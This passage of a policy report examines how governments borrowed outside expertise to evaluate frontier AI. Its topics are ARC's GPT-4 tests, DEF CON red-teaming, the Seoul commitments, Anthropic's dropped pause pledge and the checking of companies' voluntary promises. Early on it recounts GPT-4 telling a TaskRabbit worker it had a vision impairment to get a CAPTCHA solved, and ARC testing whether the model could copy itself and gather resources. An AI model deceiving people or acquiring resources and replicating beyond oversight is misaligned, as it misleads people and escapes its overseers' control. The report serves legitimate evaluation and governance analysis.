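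A government would have wanted some of the findings. Weapons experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers contained more mistakes. Security specialists found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

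The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that ARC Evals was part of, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. Its staff connected early versions of the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They also tested individual tasks, such as sending a phishing message to a particular person. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective.

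One of these tasks became famous. GPT-4 had to hire someone on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that, in ARC's full account, a person helped heavily by suggesting steps and carrying them out for the model. OpenAI left this out of its summary, so an official who relied on it would have overestimated what GPT-4 did alone.

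ARC also had too little access to judge the product that OpenAI released. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). It never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. ARC Evals later became a separate organisation called METR, which objected to being described as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it called its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude informal pilots. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to report its findings outside the companies, and had no formal assurance that those findings would affect a release. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview in Asterisk, one of the evaluators said the team was still working out when it would tell a company not to release a model.

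METR's public account of the work is dated 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out. As far as the public record shows, governments learned the result when everyone else did.

### The hackers at DEF CON

In August 2023 a contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, let the public attack chatbots from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All of these developers except Hugging Face signed the White House commitments that year, as did Scale AI, which built the testing platform. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the event to a partnership with the White House. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants.

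Participants tried to make the chatbots give false information, reveal private data or produce harmful content, and submitted some of their attempts to judges. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the judges accepted 76 per cent of attempts to produce faulty maths, 61 per cent of those on geographic misinformation and 45 per cent of those on legal misinformation. These figures don't show how often a chatbot makes mistakes in ordinary use, because participants submitted only 2,702 attempts, about one for every 61 messages they sent, and presumably chose the ones they thought had worked.

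ITPro Today reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, while CyberScoop wrote that the contest had exposed wide gaps in their safety systems. Both can be right, because a chatbot that refuses to help with a crime may still make arithmetic mistakes.

The organisers shared the results with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to Crouse (2023) in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. This gave officials evidence about several companies' products at once, which no company's own report could provide. The contest could not replace specialist testing, because a crowd of volunteers is good at finding everyday faults but cannot safely investigate whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent.

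By 2024, the volunteer testers at DEF CON were using Inspect, a free testing program written by the British government's AI Safety Institute.

### Britain's partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce named its first outside partners in September 2023. It added three companies over the following weeks, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*.

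| Partner | Work for the Taskforce |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals, with Redwood Research and RAND | Assess risks just beyond the abilities of current models, before the Bletchley summit |
| Trail of Bits, a security firm | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity |
| Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Develop tests of effects on society, with its two co-founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists |
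| Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty AI | Study how far AI improves people's abilities in specialised fields, and the weaknesses of current safeguards |

By 30 October there were 11 partners, according to the AI Safety Institute.

The Taskforce wanted a "neutral third party" to develop the tests, but few of the available experts were entirely neutral. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC who had run a research team at OpenAI, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had led a safety evaluation of an OpenAI coding model while working there. These ties don't show that either of them favoured OpenAI. Few people outside the companies had ever tested a frontier model, so excluding everyone who had worked in the industry would have deprived the Taskforce of much of the skill it needed.

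Britain also hired researchers from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. They brought some of the partners' knowledge into government, and the Taskforce depended less on outsiders as its own team grew.

### RAND and the donors

In Washington, RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, helped to write Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior scientists, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in the Biden White House. Alstott was also among the RAND researchers who worked with Britain's Taskforce.

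Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited a Politico report that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which includes the duty to report on powerful models. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, also noted that it included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. The overlap is weak evidence of RAND's influence, because the White House had been preparing the order since at least July and may already have agreed with the recommendations.

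If RAND did help draft section 4, the White House borrowed the skill to write the compute threshold that the July commitments lacked.

Critics were mainly concerned about RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It gave another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and Matheny became a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic that September. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reports that some of RAND's own staff feared it was becoming a vehicle for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the risk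 that AI could cause human extinction.

Open Philanthropy's money also reached congressional offices. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022. The three senators leading AI work for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies.

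Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and copyright, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. RAND replied that strict rules stop funders from influencing its findings. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy spokesman called the suggestion of financial motives "misguided" and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most.

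The record does not support the simplest accusation, that donors bought the rules their companies wanted. In April, Alstott sent about 40 congressional staff a plan for licensing advanced AI, but Biden's order contained no licensing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June. Raji's worry about attention is harder to dismiss, because donors can influence which questions experts study without dictating the answers. But Biden's order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

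People on both sides blamed Washington's shortage of technical staff. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government offices needed permanent experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them. Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, first joined on a similar loan from Georgetown's CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

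Six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, also objected when NIST planned to work with RAND on research for its new AI Safety Institute. They wrote to the agency's director on 14 December 2023 (Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for the planned grants and warned that outside AI safety groups often hide behind secrecy, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

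### A consortium and a nuclear agency

In February 2024 NIST brought together more than 200 organisations, including universities, civil society groups and the leading developers, in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety* described it as a group of AI "stakeholders". Its size made it hard for any single donor or think tank to dominate. But the developers were helping to write guidance for testing their own products, and joining did not oblige them to hand over a model.

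The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had the subject experts that most testers lacked, but it had no frontier model. In 2024 its specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting to see whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency and Anthropic later developed a classifier, a program that tries to distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

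Neither the agency nor Anthropic could have tested the model alone, and the weapons secrets stayed inside government. The agency still needed Anthropic's consent for the tests, and outsiders have little evidence for judging the results.

### Scale AI's chemistry test

The US government was still relying on outside expertise in October 2026, when Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both good and harm. Scale developed it with NIST's testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale had the expertise to build tests and the government understood the risks. Officials chose chemistry as the first subject.

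Scale ran the questions on about 30 frontier models. The typical model got half of them right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question, and how likely they were to answer did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that governments need private tests because models learn the answers to widely distributed ones. That is a good reason for officials to have their own test and to ask who else can see the questions. Meta, whose models such tests would assess, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025. There is no evidence that Meta saw the questions, but a government that buys its tests has to check for such conflicts. Fenkell also offered to repeat the exercise in any field officials cared about, giving them "a true governmentwide testing capacity",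 which Scale would supply.

### What borrowing could not supply

For closed models, outside experts needed the developer's permission just as officials did. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and free usage from developers. It lists its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but it evaluated two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, without the company's involvement. METR said it might expand into formal third-party evaluation, depending partly on whether governments required companies to give access.

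Because outside testers were available, a lack of in-house staff is a weaker explanation for the July 2023 commitments. OpenAI had already let ARC test GPT-4, so the White House could have asked the companies to admit testers chosen by the government instead of letting the companies choose. ARC Evals was too small to cover all seven companies, but it could have tested one or two models and reported to officials. The Frontier AI Taskforce made such an arrangement with ARC Evals within weeks, and the White House accord of September 2026 would again rely on outside auditors.

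Borrowed staff take much of what they learn with them when a contract or fellowship ends, unless the government hires them. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its Horizon fellow as a full-time staff member.

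## What did the Seoul commitments of 2024 add?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how much risk from their own models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The White House had obtained no similar promise ten months earlier. The companies also accepted a deadline, which ten of them met, at least nominally. But they kept the right to revise their approach, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

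### Who signed

Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu's signature was the most notable because no Chinese company had signed the White House commitments.

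Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian developer Magic, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, had still not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Thresholds of intolerable risk

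Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. It could base the thresholds on the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or where people would use the model. It also had to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

Suppose a company decides it will not tolerate a model that gives someone with no scientific training enough help to make a nerve agent. It tests the model for this ability before release, and during training if it thinks that appropriate, and monitors how close the model is to the threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions or tighter security around the model's weights. It then judges whether the remaining risk is below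 the threshold. If no safeguards can reduce the risk enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The company makes every judgment in this sequence. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that the company's own government has joined, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. The text sets no minimum for how strict a threshold must be, so a company could easily keep the promise by setting one that no model was likely to reach for years.

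The signatories also reaffirmed all eight of the July 2023 promises, lightly reworded and in the same order. The new material changed the arrangement in several ways.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those more powerful than the current industry frontier | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| What a company must decide in advance | Nothing | Which risks it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches them |
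| Deadline | None | A published safety framework by the Paris summit |
| Public reporting | A report on each major new model | The same, plus the framework and an account of how the company is carrying it out |
| Role of governments | To talk to the companies | To advise on thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish |

The companies' own work explains why the Seoul promises were more specific better than Britain's growing technical capacity does, even though Britain had a working institute by May 2024. Anthropic had published a policy with thresholds in September 2023. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju described the Seoul text as promoting practices like the framework her company had adopted in 2023. Governments had persuaded other companies to adopt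 a method that leading developers already used.

Letting the companies set the thresholds fits the weak form of the capacity claim, since officials who could not say which abilities were intolerable had to ask the people who built the models. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto made a similar point in the press release, writing that government leaders "lack visibility" to assess the risks of frontier models. But she was an outside academic, and no minister quoted there gave this as a reason for making the commitments voluntary. The companies might also have refused to sign if governments had set the limits.

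### What governments had to do

The companies gave governments three roles, each qualified by the words "as appropriate". A company's home government, where it has its headquarters, could help define the thresholds. The company would consider the results of any tests that government ran, and would share with it details that could not be published.

No company had to submit a model for testing, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their commitments. The signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing whether they had done so.

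These terms did little for Britain. Its institute had already begun testing models before release, but Britain was not the home government of any of the sixteen companies, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. The US government could have named the British institute as a body whose results American companies should consider, but Britain could not do so itself.

At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, also aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. As far as the public record shows, they had not agreed on any by then, so each company went on using its own. This was an obvious chance for governments to show that they could define a dangerous level of ability. But the failure is only modest evidence that they lacked the expertise, because 27 countries rarely agree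 on anything technical in nine months.

Some supporters of the commitments saw them as a step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international report on AI safety, said in the British press release that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. The trade magazine Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

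### Who met the Paris deadline

Around the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of safety frameworks, included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Magic, which had just signed, also had a framework.

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not written a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published any.

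The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, counted more strictly and reported on 19 February that only six of the sixteen companies had publicly met every part of the promise. It faulted Meta and xAI even though both had published documents; xAI's was still a draft. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

Nvidia was late, but it had signed only days before the deadline. In March, METR (2025) counted its framework as the twelfth. METR still listed twelve of the twenty in December 2025, and none of the three Chinese signatories was among them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assessed seven of the signatories on evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

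The two companies' reasons may differ. Reviewers for the institute said that Z.ai deferred entirely to Chinese government guidance. Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to give a safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that the public cannot read, although it had promised at Seoul to publish one.

The frameworks that did appear were weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

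These low scores come from judging a young field by the standards of older ones, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledged. The scores are also based on what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better without inventing anything.

Companies scored lowest on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which was close to the centre of the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent in this area, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also made no firm commitment to pause, using phrases such as "may consider". Several measured their risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, others could lower theirs too.

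It was also unclear who inside a company could stop a model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a release decision.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

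The signatories wrote into the Seoul text that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. The clause covered all eight commitments, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks were too high. On a plain reading, a company could withdraw that promise without any government's consent and still comply with the text, as long as it published its reasons.

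Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company weakening such a promise. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

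On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead set out recommendations for the whole industry, a safety "roadmap", and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with provision for outside review. It moved the company's commitments about competitors to an appendix.

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

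The argument is strongest when a rival would soon build an equally dangerous model anyway. It is weaker for a company in the lead, because stopping would at least delay the danger and give others time to prepare. The argument also applies to any promise that one company makes alone, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made this one.

Kaplan's reasoning suggests that more government testers could have told Anthropic how dangerous its models were, but that stopping its rivals would have taken a rule binding all of them. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made a similar point, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Anthropic's account of its decision therefore points to missing legal authority more than to missing technical capacity, though that account is also convenient for a company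 that wanted to keep training.

Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. It lists no such copy for version 3.0, perhaps because it had rewritten so much of the document. METR's *Published company policies* lists a still later version, 3.4. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy must first work out which version applied at the time.

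The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic still paused some training after dropping the pledge. Both it and OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after incidents involving their AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter that sought government help in building a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Kaplan had signed the letter, which was consistent with his objection in February to stopping alone.

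## Could governments check whether companies kept their promises?

Governments could have checked four of the eight White House promises, at least in part, by reading the companies' websites and using their products. Checking the other four would have required access to the companies' records and systems, or more clearly worded promises. More people trained to evaluate models would have made a significant difference in checking only one of the eight, the promise to red-team.

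### Guarding the weights

The signatories promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a single theft could undo most other precautions. Suppose an American official had wanted to check in 2024 whether one company had kept this promise.

The White House text called for limited access to model weights, a "robust insider threat detection program" and an "appropriately secure environment". An official would check the limit on access by comparing the list of people who can open the files with the work they do, then reading the logs to see who had opened them. The official would check the insider programme by asking the security team which alerts it had received and what it did about them. A tester might also pose as a dishonest employee and try to copy a file. Checking the environment would mean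 finding every copy of the weights, including backups, and trying to break in.

The official would therefore need:

- access to the company's systems, logs and staff
- people who know computer security, who are often not the people who test chatbots
- a standard for how much security is enough
- a legal right to enter, or the company's consent

The US government could probably have found people to check companies' security, because American intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have long employed specialists in guarding secrets. Finding a standard to check against was harder. Companies had promised to detect insider threats in a way consistent with how they protected their "most valuable intellectual property", so a company that was careless with all its secrets could arguably comply. RAND published a study on securing model weights in 2024, but no company had promised to follow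 it. The commitments also gave nobody the right to enter a company's premises.

A team of model evaluators could have learned almost nothing about how well a company protected its model weights, because a model gives the same answers whether its weights are secure or stolen. Biden's October 2023 executive order required the largest developers to report how they protected their weights, but this gave officials only the companies' own accounts.

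### A scorecard from public documents

The White House set up no way of monitoring the promises. Four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford did some of that monitoring themselves, scoring all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 indicators based on the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole group settled disagreements. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies published up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that companies could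 control their own scores by choosing what to publish.

The average score was 52 per cent, or a point or two higher in the paper's final text. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first seven companies, scored lowest with 13 per cent.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned all three points. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

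The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, had the six highest scores. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fitted the July group's business better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

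### Silence and breach

A company could score zero without breaking its promise. Only the promise on public reports obliged companies to publish anything, and companies that guard their weights well have a reason to say little about how they do it. Adobe, for example, red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it tested for, according to Wang and colleagues.

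Some of the zero scores may be for models that the promises did not cover. The July text applied to models more powerful than the industry's best, while the version for the September signatories applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, whichever text the company had signed.

The method also marks down companies that kept their word. The White House text lets a company meet the promise on rewards for reporting flaws by either setting up a new scheme or adding AI to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Adobe, which had added AI to its existing scheme, got only 50 per cent on a promise it had apparently kept. Half the companies had done at least one of the two, but the average score on this promise was 34 per cent.

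A high score also does not prove that a company kept its promise. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but many of them had nothing to label because they made no models of that kind. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Even that may not have been a breach, because the White House text sets no minimum for testing.

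The two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of their initial scores. Coin tosses would have matched about half the time, so this is respectable but not high. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and civil servants working from the same documents would have had the same problem.

The study measures what companies chose to show. It is still a good guide to what governments could have learned, because the researchers could see roughly what an official with no special access could see.

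Other checks have relied on similar evidence. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories for their own accounts a year after they signed, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarised the magazine's findings as progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting. The Future of Life Institute's June 2026 index uses more recent evidence, but it grades safety practices in general rather than scoring each White House promise.

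### Sorting the eight promises

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | What a checker would do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | Yes | Make a picture with the product, look for the label and try the company's detection tool | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | Yes, but not whether they are complete | Read the report | 64% |
| Share information on risks | Only whether the company joined a forum | Look up the forum's members | 50% |
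| Reward people who report flaws | Yes | Read the rules of the scheme | 34% |
| Red-team new models | No, they would need access | Examine the test records and repeat some of the tests | 35% |
| Protect unreleased weights | No, they would need access | Inspect systems, logs and staff practices | 17% |
| Give priority to research on harms | No, it is too vague | Nothing definite | 55% |
| Help with society's great challenges | No, it is too vague | Nothing definite | 35% |

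Wang and colleagues calculated the average scores, and the sorting is a judgement based on the wording of the text. The two promises that outsiders cannot check without access have low scores. Companies may have done less where outsiders could not check, or they may have done the work and published little about it. The scores do not show which explanation is correct.

Even when outsiders can see what a company did, a promise may be worded too loosely for them to judge whether the company kept it. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, told Transformer that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not reward people for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought these schemes technically met the promise, and that even one that excluded many problems with models "arguably complies". But he counted OpenAI's scheme as a failure because it excluded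 problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks based on evidence gathered up to five months later, so either the scheme had changed or they read the promise more generously.

Outsiders also can't see whether companies kept much of their promise to share information. All 16 companies met the part about joining a forum by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but what members tell one another is mostly private. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave its testing institute access to their models. Officials, unlike outsiders, could check from their own files whether companies had shared information with the government. It was even easier to see who had missed the Seoul deadline, by checking whether each company had a safety framework on its website.

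Government evaluators would have been most useful on red-teaming. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. Government testers with access to the models could have run the self-copying test, and Meta's Llama weights were already public.

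This evidence counts against part of the weak form of the capacity claim, which holds that governments had too little technical capacity to check the promises. The claim is correct for red-teaming. But for promises that anyone can check, the government needed only a few people with time to read, and it published no such check. Even skilled staff could not have checked the vaguest promises.

### A deception case

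The FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, as one of its officials suggested in 2023. According to *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, deception requires a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means, roughly, that it could affect the consumer's decisions.

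Another law firm, Kelley Drye, applied this test to the White House promises within days of the announcement. Its *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* pointed out that senior people from the companies had publicly affirmed the promises and that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had published commitments on their own websites. In a deception case, the FTC would ask how an ordinary person understood the words, so vague drafting protects a company less than it would in a contract. State governments have almost the same powers.

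The FTC has enforced voluntary commitments before. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States, and has challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own codes. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency's warning that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

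The AI promises would be harder to enforce than the data-transfer ones. Many of the data-transfer cases were simple to prove because a company had claimed a certification that had lapsed, which anyone could look up. The FTC might struggle to show that a false statement about weight security was material, because people choosing a chatbot rarely ask how its developer stores the weights. It would have a better case over false statements about safety tests that customers relied on. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, has probably not deceived anyone about its future conduct. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

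Unlike the White House, the FTC can demand documents from a company it is investigating. A well-founded suspicion that a company had broken one of its promises could therefore have let the government see internal records without any new law.

Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the promises, but the agency seems to have brought no deception case over them by October 2026. Its earlier AI work largely concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. In one such case, Workado agreed to settle allegations that it had made misleading claims about its AI product's performance, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reported. The ban on deception is one of the main laws the FTC can use, and the same article quotes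 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saying that for now the agency should limit itself to enforcing existing laws on AI.

A case became more likely in autumn 2026, when an FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency then demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing material, according to a source who spoke to Axios and was cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If investigators compare the safeguards with the marketing, they will come close to checking whether the companies kept their promises. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe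 of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Those laws cover much more than broken pledges, so the suit alone does not show that the 2023 promises are enforceable.

### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical companies had tried pledges without penalties much earlier. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40 per cent in 1980 to 58 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, found that trade associations adopt environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government consider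 untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. The association had about 180 members, and each had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described activities and left the results to each company. One called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves every year, and the chief executive signed the findings. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did not require outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

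King and Lenox set out two theories of how members would behave. Members might comply without penalties because laggards would be embarrassed in front of their peers, new norms would spread, and companies would learn useful methods from one another. Or polluters might join to improve their image, and members might adopt the codes on paper but skimp on the work. The programme would then act as a "smoke screen", because all its members look alike to outsiders.

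King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members and concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), an earlier Australian study of the program, also found that companies had trouble acting together. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists free riding among the causes. When one company's failure harms the whole industry's reputation, each company has a reason to leave the effort to the others.

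The White House signatories could also hide poor performance behind their commitments. Their scores ranged from 13 to 83 per cent, but a customer who knew only that a company had signed could not have told the highest scorer from the lowest.

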